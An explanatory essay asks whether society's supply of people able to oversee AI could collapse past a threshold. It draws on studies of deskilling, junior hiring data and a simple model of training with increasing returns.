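# Does society's capacity for human oversight of AI have a collapse threshold?

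## What a collapse threshold would mean for human oversight

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people check what AI systems do, correct their mistakes and stop them when necessary. Many laws and company policies rely on it; the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight works only if the overseers know the work well enough to spot errors, and people mostly learn that by doing the work themselves. Institutions are now handing much of this work to AI, so fewer people practise it and fewer beginners learn it. The supply of competent overseers may shrink roughly in proportion to the work handed over, or it may hold up for a while and then collapse once too few institutions still do the work themselves.

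Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size use AI to read scans, and 60 of them stop teaching junior doctors to read scans unaided. If skill shrinks in proportion, the other 40 preserve about 40% of it, and a 41st would preserve a little more. But a profession also needs enough students to fill its courses, people to teach them, and careers that make the years of training worthwhile. If 40 hospitals are too few to sustain these, training eventually fails everywhere, including in those 40, and the money they spent on it only delays the loss. One more teaching hospital would not prevent this, but ten more might be enough to save the profession.

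*Oversight capacity* is the ability of people in a society to check, correct and if necessary replace the work of AI systems. It depends on an *expertise stock*, the number of people who can do a kind of work unaided, weighted by how well they do it. The *training pipeline* refills this stock by turning beginners into experts through study, junior work and supervised practice. *Restraint* is an institution's choice to keep people doing work that it could hand to AI. The 40 hospitals practise restraint even if they use AI every day, as long as their juniors still learn to read scans without it.

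The two outcomes for the hospitals correspond to two kinds of good. Each further contribution to a *graded good* provides somewhat more of it, and there is no level at which the good appears or vanishes. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) gives the example of residents phoning city hall about a pothole. The first call makes the chance of a repair 40%, the second raises it to 70%, the third to 80%, and by the sixth it is 90%. With a *threshold good*, people get the good only if total contributions reach a certain level. The usual example is a bridge, which *Slices and Lumps* (Fennell, 2019) describes as worthless once a single chunk of the span is missing.

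If oversight improves gradually with total effort, each institution is tempted to leave the work to others, whereas if oversight collapses below some threshold of effort, institutions mainly need to coordinate. *Continuous and Step-level Pay-off Functions in Public Good Games* draws this contrast for public goods in general.

### Where the worry comes from

The worry predates today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where automation left operators to monitor the machine and take over when it failed. She argued that automation undermines their ability to do either. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Taking over also requires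 more skill than average, because something has usually gone wrong.

Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practice would leave operators with little they could understand or remember. Monitoring is just as hard, because engineers install the automatic system to do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. She proposed modest remedies, either a short period of hands-on control in each shift or practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* credits Bainbridge's paper with considerable influence on research into how people and machines work together.

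Most of this is about individual operators, but Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The risk is then that skilled operators run out, as well as that individual operators forget what they know. A plant can look safe for as long as the veterans stay, even if nobody is learning to replace them. Bainbridge did not claim that the supply of skilled operators would collapse at a particular level.

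The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies her reasoning to AI. It argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people hand it more work and so lose the practice that would let them catch its errors. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and slowly gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. Trust in a system that is usually right adds to the problem, as do rules that a token reviewer can satisfy. Each round of delegation leaves the next round of oversight "a little thinner". The article describes a gradual decline and names no point at which a society's supply of overseers would collapse.

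*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the concern from operators to whole institutions. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. Governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and officials and soldiers could refuse orders. The paper points to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. AI that does the work of clerks, soldiers and taxpayers could reduce that dependence much further. Oversight boards might survive but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy.

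This paper does not assert a collapse threshold. It leaves to future research the questions of where thresholds and tipping points lie and when human influence becomes "critically compromised". The authors do say that limits on AI will be "much less effective if they are not widely adopted", which could suggest a minimum number of participants, but their reason is economic competition. If some countries hold back and others do not, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say. That could reduce the value of restraint smoothly, with no sudden jump. The authors also fear that the loss of human influence may be impossible to reverse, since it could damage the means by which societies correct their course, but a permanent loss can still happen gradually.

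In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) also reads Kulveit and colleagues' paper as an account of slow and effectively irreversible drift. He groups it with work by Krook (2025), who also expects a slow decline, but one that reaches a tipping point at which humanity loses control of society. His main complaint is that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and omit feedback that would slow the process, such as organised public opposition. The complaint also applies to the supply of experts. A shortage of doctors who can read scans might raise their pay and draw students back in, and if this effect were strong enough, it would prevent a collapse.

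### Four things people call a threshold

Writers on this subject use "threshold" for at least four different claims. The figures below are invented.

| Name | What it is a level of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable stock | The expertise stock | A profession of 1,000 scan readers renews itself. If a wave of retirements cuts it below 300, it keeps shrinking, although the same conditions would still sustain 1,000. |
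| Tipping point | An outside condition, such as AI accuracy or the share of work delegated | Once AI is accurate enough, hospitals hire so few juniors that no large body of readers can sustain itself. |
| Critical share | The share of institutions practising restraint | Training survives if 50 of 100 hospitals keep teaching and fails if only 40 do. |
| Loss of effective checking | One person's understanding | A doctor who has not read a scan alone for years approves whatever the AI reports. |

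Loss of effective checking is the most familiar of these, because regulators worry about it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the EU's privacy watchdog, warns that just including a human is unlikely to stop an automated system from producing wrongful outcomes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) repeats a warning by Koulu that the human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell". Oversight by someone who can no longer do the work "stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature", according to the World Economic Forum article.

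Each reviewer may well have a collapse threshold even if society has none. Reviewers reach theirs at different times, so the number who can still check properly may fall quite smoothly. Fennell illustrates the general pattern with a stable owner who cannot cut his team by a fraction of a horse when oats become slightly more expensive, although the horse market as a whole still adjusts smoothly. Personal thresholds do determine whom to count in the expertise stock, because a reviewer who has the right certificate but can no longer do the work adds next to nothing to it.

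The minimum viable stock and the tipping point are harder to tell apart, and scientists in other fields use "tipping point" for both. In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways a system can shift. In one, outside conditions change until the system can no longer stay in its present state. The Dutch lake Veluwemeer stayed clear for many years while nutrients flowed in, until the water grew too cloudy for underwater plants. Losing the plants made it cloudier still, and the lake turned murky in the late 1960s. In the other, conditions stay the same and a shock hits the system itself, as when a severe winter kills much of an animal population. Van Nes and colleagues suggest keeping the phrase broad enough to cover both and asking writers to specify when they mean only one. For oversight, the two need separate names, because someone who watches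 only the accuracy of AI would miss a collapse that began with a wave of retirements. *The enrichment paradox*, a 2026 paper, uses "critical threshold" for a level of AI capability, which is a tipping point as the table defines it.

The number of readers the profession needs to recover from a shock depends on how accurate AI is. Suppose that at today's AI accuracy the profession settles at 1,000 readers and recovers from any shock that leaves more than 300. As AI improves and junior posts grow scarcer, it might settle at 800 and need 500 to recover. This change may not look dramatic, but a wave of retirements that the profession would once have survived could now make it collapse. The tipping point is the AI accuracy at which the two numbers meet, because the profession then has no high level to return to. *Tipping Points* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) similarly observes that worsening human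 rights conditions can create the potential for a political uprising.

Whether partial restraint can work depends on the critical share, which the other two quantities determine. The share of work delegated is itself an outside condition, so its tipping point sets the critical share. If training fails once more than 55 of the 100 hospitals have delegated the work, at least 45 must hold back. This holds while the stock is still large. If the stock has already fallen below its minimum, it will keep shrinking even if 45 hospitals hold back, and more will have to do so for it to recover.

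Better AI would also change the threshold. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the Amazon, which people often say will die back at 40% deforestation. Depending on temperature, rainfall and other conditions, the forest might survive losing half its trees or collapse after losing a fifth. A claim that "40% of hospitals is enough" would also need to state the conditions under which it holds.

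The argument so far assumes a *shared stock*, one pool of experts that all the hospitals draw on and replenish. If each hospital instead keeps a *separate stock*, with its own teachers and juniors, there is no critical share, because the 40 can carry on whatever the other 60 do. Each hospital might have a minimum stock below which its own teaching fails, but the society-wide total would still fall roughly in line with the number of hospitals that gave up.

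### Steep declines and lasting losses

A steep fall in expertise would not necessarily mean there was a threshold. Oliver and colleagues give a second example of a pothole, this one in a poor district with little political influence. The chance of a repair is just 1% after 20 calls and 10% after 40, but 90% after 60. The curve is very steep between 40 and 60 calls, but it has no gap, and every call adds something. If skill depended on hospitals in this way, most of the effort of the first 40 hospitals would be wasted, much as it would be under a true threshold. The difference would appear if hospitals resumed training, because on a merely steep curve they would regain skill along the same path by which they lost it.

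A true threshold requires change that feeds on itself. Abrams and colleagues require three things of a tipping point: feedback that amplifies change, a point at which a small further push has a large effect, and persistence afterwards. The feedback must also be strong enough to keep the process going. If ten teachers leave and their absence drives out five more, whose absence drives out two or three, and so on, the losses stop at about 20. If ten departures cause twelve, and those twelve cause more than fourteen, the losses keep growing with no further push from outside. By this standard, the rapid spread of smartphones was not a tipping point, because it lacked a sharp threshold. Slow change can also cross a threshold. Ice sheets take millennia to collapse, and a profession whose members work for 40 years could be unable to recover long before its numbers looked alarming.

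*Hysteresis* means that a loss does not reverse when the condition that caused it is reversed. Water can stay liquid somewhat below 0 °C, but once it has frozen, warming it back to the temperature at which it froze will not melt it. Similarly, to clear a murky lake, managers typically have to cut nutrients far below the level at which the lake turned murky. For the hospitals, hysteresis would mean that if 50 of them had once been enough to sustain training, returning to 50 after a collapse would not restore it.

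Slow recovery alone is not hysteresis. If hospitals reopened their courses and the stock grew back over 15 years, the loss would have been long but reversible. Hysteresis also doesn't make recovery impossible. Abrams and colleagues use the term to mean only that the system will not return by itself. People can dredge the sediment out of a lake, and hospitals could bring in teachers from abroad or pay retired doctors to come back, while any remain.

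## Measuring the supply of people who can oversee AI

Nobody measures the stock of expertise directly. Statistical offices and professional bodies count licences, jobs and students, which are only rough proxies for it. These counts change at very different speeds, so a profession can look healthy by one count while it is in trouble by another.

Overseers don't all need the same skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer checks whether the system's performance drifts. Only the radiologists need to be able to read a scan. The expertise stock includes only them, since everyone else depends on them to establish which reports were wrong.

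### What to count

| Measure | What it misses | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed headcount | Whether licence holders can still do the work | Last, as people retire |
| People who pass an unaided test | Whether they check carefully on an ordinary day | As soon as skill changes, if anyone runs the test |
| Active teachers | Whether they have enough students and real cases to teach with | Often before headcount |
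| Junior posts | Whether juniors do the work themselves or hand it to AI | Within months of a change in hiring |
| Enrolment | How many students will finish, find posts and become competent | First, years ahead of headcount |

Licensed headcount is the easiest figure to find and the slowest to change. Suppose a profession has 1,000 scan readers, 2.5% retire each year, and 25 newcomers replace them after ten years of training. If enrolment halves today, headcount stays at 1,000 for the next ten years and is still about 890 ten years after that.

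Skill can fade much faster without affecting headcount. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, though a headcount would still have included them.

An unaided test measures the skill itself, but someone has to decide what to test. In the position paper *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers need to keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the cognitive integrity threshold. A person above this threshold can find faults in the AI's output, rebuild the reasoning behind that output under time pressure, and recognise cases that need to go to someone else. They would test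 software engineers by planting bugs for them to diagnose, and doctors by putting errors into patient charts. They don't require overseers to be able to do the whole job by hand, so if they are right, a count of people who can do the work unaided leaves out some competent overseers.

The paper also claims that, as understanding fades, oversight often collapses at this threshold instead of declining steadily. The claim is about individual reviewers, not a whole profession, and the paper argues for it without measuring where the threshold lies.

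Testing what people can do without AI has become difficult. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, piloted an experiment on programmers in which one group had to work without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

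The people who sit a test may also be atypical. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied the practice records of competitive programmers, looking for signs of AI help such as more solutions that were right first time. Among recent entrants who reached a major contest that prohibits AI, those whose practice had shifted further towards these signs tended to do better without AI. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to avoid practising, leaving those who use it to support their practice. If so, studying only the finalists might make AI seem harmless to skill, because many of the people it harmed never qualified. Counting how many people pass is therefore a better way to estimate an expertise stock than averaging the scores of those who reach the test.

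### Skilled people who do not check

A reviewer who could catch an error may still not look for it. Bastani and Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, studied what employers must pay to keep people carefully checking AI that rarely fails. According to the school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that pay rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers spend their effort on output that is almost always right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

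A simple version shows why. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a careful check takes effort worth *c* to the reviewer and catches an error with probability *q*. The employer pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be right. Checking raises the reviewer's chance of getting the bonus by *pq*, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least *c*/(*pq*). If a check takes $1 worth of effort and catches every error, the bonus for each correct output must be at least $10 when the AI is wrong one time in ten, and at least $1,000 when it is wrong one time in a thousand.

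According to Knowledge at Wharton, firms may respond by delaying the AI, letting it run unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Planted errors, which Lin and colleagues propose as a test of understanding, could also motivate people to check. If the employer plants a mistake in one output in twenty and pays $20 for each one found, a reviewer can earn an average of $1 per output, which covers the $1 cost of checking it however rarely the AI fails.

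None of this involves any loss of skill. Skilled scan readers at a hospital could stop checking the AI's results, and better incentives might have them checking again within weeks. After enough years without practice, incentives would no longer be enough, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. We therefore can't tell from missed errors alone whether a society has lost the capacity for oversight or has only stopped using it.

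Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested a related failure in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people with access to AI answered more questions but were right only about a third as often. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

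Money helped a little in the fourth experiment, where some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder of this before every question. Those with AI then declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while those without it declined 41% instead of 32%. Professionals might respond more strongly because they have more at stake, such as a doctor's licence. Catrinescu (2026) also notes in *The Capability Transfer* that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right, which is the situation most overseers are in.

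### How much there is to check

A group of experts large enough to check today's AI output may be too small to check next year's. If the number of scan readers falls from 1,000 to 900 while the number of AI reports doubles, a headcount would show only a 10% decline, but each reader would have 2.2 times as many reports to check.

There are signs that checking AI is becoming a job of its own. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots affect most, including accountants, lawyers, teachers and software developers. About 17% of users whose employers had promoted chatbots said the tools had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 8% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote them. The new tasks included reviewing the quality of AI output and checking that it complied with rules.

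How fast demand for overseers grows depends on the kind of oversight. A radiologist who corrects individual reports has twice the work when there are twice the reports. An auditor can estimate the AI's error rate from a random sample, and a sample of 1,000 reports is almost as informative about a million reports as about 100,000. Better AI makes the auditor's job harder, because a system that errs once in a thousand reports would produce only about one error in that sample. An audit also doesn't help patients whose reports weren't sampled. A society short of experts could therefore still measure how often its AI fails long after it lost the ability to correct most of the failures.

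### Evidence on skill

The best-known field study concerns colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight adenomas on the screen. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Catrinescu reports that the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With a sample of 1,443 procedures, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

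The study was observational, which the researchers acknowledge could have distorted the result. The paper does not fully describe how patients were selected for examination without AI once it was in use. If those patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with no change in skill. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of detection after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures, but they could adjust only for differences that had been recorded.

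Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. The authors suggest that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which describes a drop in effort and attention more than a loss of skill. Three months is also too short for many missed adenomas to come to light, so the study can't show whether doctors would have recovered after learning what they had missed. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

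Shen and Tamkin's main experiment has a stronger design, though it measures failure to learn rather than loss of existing skill. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two short tasks, using a code library new to all of them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. On average, AI did not make people significantly faster on the tasks.

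The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer most needs. Programmers working without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. This complicates the suggestion by Lin and colleagues that overseers needn't be able to do the whole job. Trained overseers may not need to do the whole job, but people seem to learn to spot errors by doing it.

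Among participants who used AI, quiz scores varied with how they used it. Four had it write all their code, and they finished fastest but averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They finished second fastest and averaged 65%, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the seven may have scored higher because they were more eager to learn. Participants also had at most 35 minutes for the two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much a programmer would learn over a year.

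Other trials have found both harm and benefit, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without AI. An unrestricted chatbot improved practice results by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127%, and those students showed no detectable deficit in the exam. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

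Fan argues more broadly that nobody can scale these findings up to a society, or tell from current data whether AI is eroding skill across a population. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these show what people produced with AI, not what they could do without it. Experiments measure unaided skill, but in at most about a thousand people at a time.

### Evidence on the training pipeline

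The most closely watched figures on junior jobs come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier.

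Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The shortfall arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. It appears in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. The trend has continued since June. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year before, the 34th consecutive month of decline.

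Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's effect. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. It also shrinks when they account for education. Draft slides by Chandar on the California State Senate's website compare young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations up to April 2026. Employment growth was 19% slower in the most exposed fifth, but only 10% slower after accounting for how many college graduates an occupation employs, and 9% slower after also accounting for interest rates and remote work. It is unclear why the education adjustment reduces the gap so much. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The Stanford Digital Economy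 Lab, which updates the figures monthly, adds that with the broadest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) takes a more direct approach and compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, using the résumés of about 65 million US workers. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 of 281,000 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend. Slower hiring again accounts for most of the fall.

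The study also found that tasks AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI. A firm can therefore keep a junior post but remove the practice that juniors learn from, which a count of posts would not show. Hosseini and Lichtinger think junior hiring fell too soon after ChatGPT's release for AI to have already taken over the work, and suggest that firms hired less because they expected it to. If firms have overestimated AI, they may start hiring juniors again.

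In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024 and found no effect of chatbots on either. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the US, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Researchers in Norway compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs before and after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026), they found no displacement so far, even though Norway had the highest workplace use of generative AI in Europe in 2025, at 35% of workers.

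These results may be compatible. The American study identifies firms that recruit specialists to build AI into their work, while the Danish one counts any workplace that encourages chatbots, a much smaller commitment. The Danish records also end in 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now. Alternatively, something other than AI may have reduced junior hiring everywhere, or firms may have cut back in anticipation of AI whether or not they used it. Restraint in using AI would then offer less protection, because an institution could keep its people doing the work and still stop hiring beginners.

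More recent indicators are also mixed. Catrinescu reports that US entry-level job advertisements on Indeed fell 7.5% between May 2025 and May 2026, while senior ones rose 14.7%. But employers' plans for hiring the class of 2026 improved from a median cut of 2.4% in an autumn survey to a rise of 5.6% in the spring. IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US, partly to secure its future supply of senior staff. It also shifted the jobs from coding towards work with customers, so the extra posts may not produce many people who can check code.

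Enrolment in US computing programmes, the field where junior hiring attracted the most concern, fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from colleges. Students who stayed away this year would mostly have looked for their first jobs around 2030, so the effect on the number of experienced programmers is still many years off. The fall could be a response to fewer junior posts, in which case enrolment would settle at a new level once it matched them. It could also feed on itself if departments that lose students cut teachers and courses and so attract even fewer students, and one year's figure is not enough to tell which is happening.

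### Why the figures fit both a threshold and a gradual decline

There is good evidence that some ways of using AI stop people from learning a skill, and weaker evidence that experienced people perform worse without AI once they are used to it. In the US, young people hold fewer jobs in some occupations exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible cause of part of that. These are changes in individual skill and in the flow of newcomers. Whether there is a collapse threshold depends on how they affect the total number of people who can oversee AI, which changes slowly.

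To see how slowly, suppose that 2.5% of the 1,000 scan readers still retire each year, but the number of newcomers falls by 19%, from 25 a year to about 20. In one version of the profession, training continues at the new level no matter how many readers remain, and their number gradually falls to 810. In the other version, training stops if there are fewer than 900 readers. Both versions have the same number of readers each year for the first 29 years. In the 30th year the number drops below 900, so training stops in the second version and the profession eventually dies out.

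The headcounts in the two cases are identical during those 29 years, so no statistical test could tell them apart from headcount alone. A real threshold would probably be less abrupt and might give some warning, but the AI data cover less than four years, about a tenth of a working life. Checking whether the decline is speeding up doesn't help much either. The shortfall in young people's employment grew by nearly half a percentage point a month up to July 2025 and by a little over a third of a point a month in the following year. This lack of acceleration doesn't rule out a threshold, because in the example above the decline slows every year until training stops.

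Data on teaching would be more informative than more years of the same figures. If training has a threshold, hospitals that still teach should find it harder to fill courses and keep instructors as other hospitals stop teaching; if it has none, they should be able to continue much as before. None of these studies counts active teachers or tracks institutions that keep training after others stop.

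## A simple model with and without a threshold

The figures on hiring and skill fit both a slow decline and an eventual collapse, and an assumption about training separates the two. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) sets out a model in which a single number determines which one occurs. The model tracks "adaptive capacity", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which grows when people diagnose, test and correct things themselves and fades when their work becomes pure routine. Overseers need the same ability when AI fails in a new way, so the model's equation can also represent a stock of expertise.

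### What goes into the model

The stock is *z*, a fraction of the largest stock possible. It runs from 0, when nobody can do the work unaided, to 1. In each unit of time it changes by

η*sz*^γ(1 − *z*) − ρ(1 − *s*)*z*

The term before the minus sign is the skill gained through practice, and the term after it is the skill lost. Practice, *s*, is the share of people's own searching and testing that continues after AI arrives. η (eta) is the rate at which practice builds skill, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which unused skill disappears. The factor 1 − *z* slows growth as the stock nears its maximum. γ (gamma) sets how strongly training depends on existing experts.

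Battu uses η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2. Practice is 0.85 without AI and 0.25 with full use of AI. If the stock is 0.8 and people don't use AI, they gain 4 × 0.85 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.44, and lose 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12, so the stock grows. With full use of AI, they gain only about 0.13 and lose 0.60, so it shrinks quickly.

The equation represents retirement poorly. It implies no losses for a profession in full practice (*s* = 1), but a real profession loses a few per cent of its members every year however much they practise. The model therefore somewhat underestimates losses in professions that use little AI.

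### Why γ decides the answer

If half of a profession's experts disappear and the rest practise as much as before, losses halve, because half as much skill is there to lose. The effect on training depends on γ. Leaving aside the 1 − *z* factor, training also halves if γ is 1, so the remaining experts replace themselves as well as before. If γ is 2, training falls to a quarter, and they replace themselves only half as well. If γ is 0.5, training falls only to 71% of its earlier level, and they replace themselves better than before. *Increasing returns in training* means that γ is above 1, so doubling the existing experts, teachers and routines more than doubles the skill that an hour of practice builds.

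With γ = 2, a small profession can't replace itself even under conditions that would sustain a large one. The stock holds steady when gains equal losses, which with these numbers means 4*sz*(1 − *z*) = 1 − *s*. Since *z*(1 − *z*) is at most a quarter, the left side is at most *s*. A steady stock therefore requires *s* to be at least 1 − *s*, which means at least 0.5.

At the original practice level of 0.85, the stock settles at about 0.95 and recovers from any shock that leaves it above 0.05, its minimum viable stock. If practice drops to 0.6, the stock settles at 0.79 and the minimum viable stock rises to 0.21. When practice drops to 0.5, the settling point and the minimum viable stock meet at 0.5. This tipping point occurs at 58% of full AI use. With any less practice, the stock falls towards zero wherever it started.

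Battu concentrates on γ above 1, but the same equation behaves very differently with γ = 1. The steady stock is then 1 − (1 − *s*)/(4*s*), which is 0.96 when practice is 0.85, 0.75 when practice is 0.5, and 0.25 when everyone uses AI fully. It would decline to zero without a jump, reaching it at a practice level of 0.2, or ρ/(η + ρ) in general. If practice recovers while some stock is left, the stock climbs back along the same curve.

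This curve gets steeper as practice falls, though. Cutting practice from 0.85 to 0.80 lowers the stock by about 0.02, while cutting it from 0.30 to 0.25 lowers it by 0.17. An observer who saw expertise falling faster and faster might wrongly suspect a threshold.

With γ below 1, training is relatively strongest when few experts remain, so both decline and recovery are smooth. At γ = 0.5, even full use of AI leaves a stock of 0.48.

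How far γ is above 1 also matters. The smallest stock that can hold steady, just before collapse, is (γ − 1)/γ of the maximum. That is half for γ = 2 and a third for γ = 1.5, but only 9% for γ = 1.1. A profession with slightly increasing returns would therefore shrink to a small fraction of its maximum before it reached the threshold, and crossing it would make little further difference.

Hysteresis comes from the minimum viable stock. Battu simulates AI use rising to its maximum, staying there for a while and returning to zero. By then the stock has fallen too low, and it keeps shrinking even though the original conditions are back. With these numbers, that happens once the stock falls below 0.05, which would take about five units of time if everyone used AI fully. One unit is the time in which a stock with no practice would lose 63% of its value. Someone then has to rebuild the stock directly,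 for example through apprenticeships or retraining, or make training more effective for long enough to carry the stock past the minimum.

### How many institutions must hold back

Battu's model has a single level of AI use for everybody. The next step, to a critical share of institutions, is not in that paper. Let a share *x* of institutions practise restraint and keep practice at 0.85, while the others use AI fully and let it fall to 0.25. If they all draw on one shared stock, average practice is what counts:

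*s* = 0.85*x* + 0.25(1 − *x*) = 0.25 + 0.6*x*

Practice reaches the tipping point of 0.5 when *x* is 0.417, so the critical share is about 42%. If 40% of institutions hold back, practice is 0.49 and the stock eventually falls to zero. If 50% hold back, practice is 0.55 and the stock settles near 0.71.

| Case | Final capacity if 40% hold back | Final capacity if 50% hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns (γ = 2), one shared stock | 0 | 0.71 |
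| No increasing returns (γ = 1), one shared stock | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Increasing returns (γ = 2), separate stocks | 0.38 | 0.48 |

With γ = 1, the stock rises by about 0.06 when ten more institutions in every hundred hold back, which is useful but not decisive. There is no critical share, because a quarter of the maximum stock survives even if no institution holds back. The model has a threshold only if training has increasing returns.

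If each institution has its own stock of capacity, those that hold back keep about 0.95 and the rest end with none. Society's total is then 0.95*x*, which rises in a straight line with *x*, the share that holds back. There is therefore a critical share only if institutions draw on a shared stock and returns are increasing.

Sharing helps only if enough institutions hold back. When 50% do, the shared stock is 1.5 times the total of the separate stocks, because the institutions that hold back also sustain a pool of experts for the rest. At 40%, the rest leave everyone worse off. A hospital that doubts enough others will keep teaching therefore has a reason to keep its own teachers out of the common pool, if it can.

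The collapse at 40% would be hard to notice. The stock takes about 30 units of time to fall from 0.95 to 0.1, compared with 4 if nobody holds back. For more than half of that time, the stock lies between 0.6 and 0.4, where it would seem to have stabilised at a lower level.

When the stock has fallen to 0.2, about 60% of institutions must hold back to reverse the decline. At 0.1, 81% must hold back, and below 0.05 the decline can't be reversed even if all of them do.

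Battu describes the parameters as illustrations, not calibrated estimates, and the critical share is sensitive to all of them, so 42% is not a forecast. The share would be 32% if practice built skill a quarter faster, and 54% if it built skill a quarter more slowly. It would be 24% with γ at 1.5 and 63% with γ at 3. If full use of AI removed 0.50 of practice instead of 0.60, the share would be 30%, and if it removed less than 0.35, nobody would need to hold back.

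### Does training have increasing returns?

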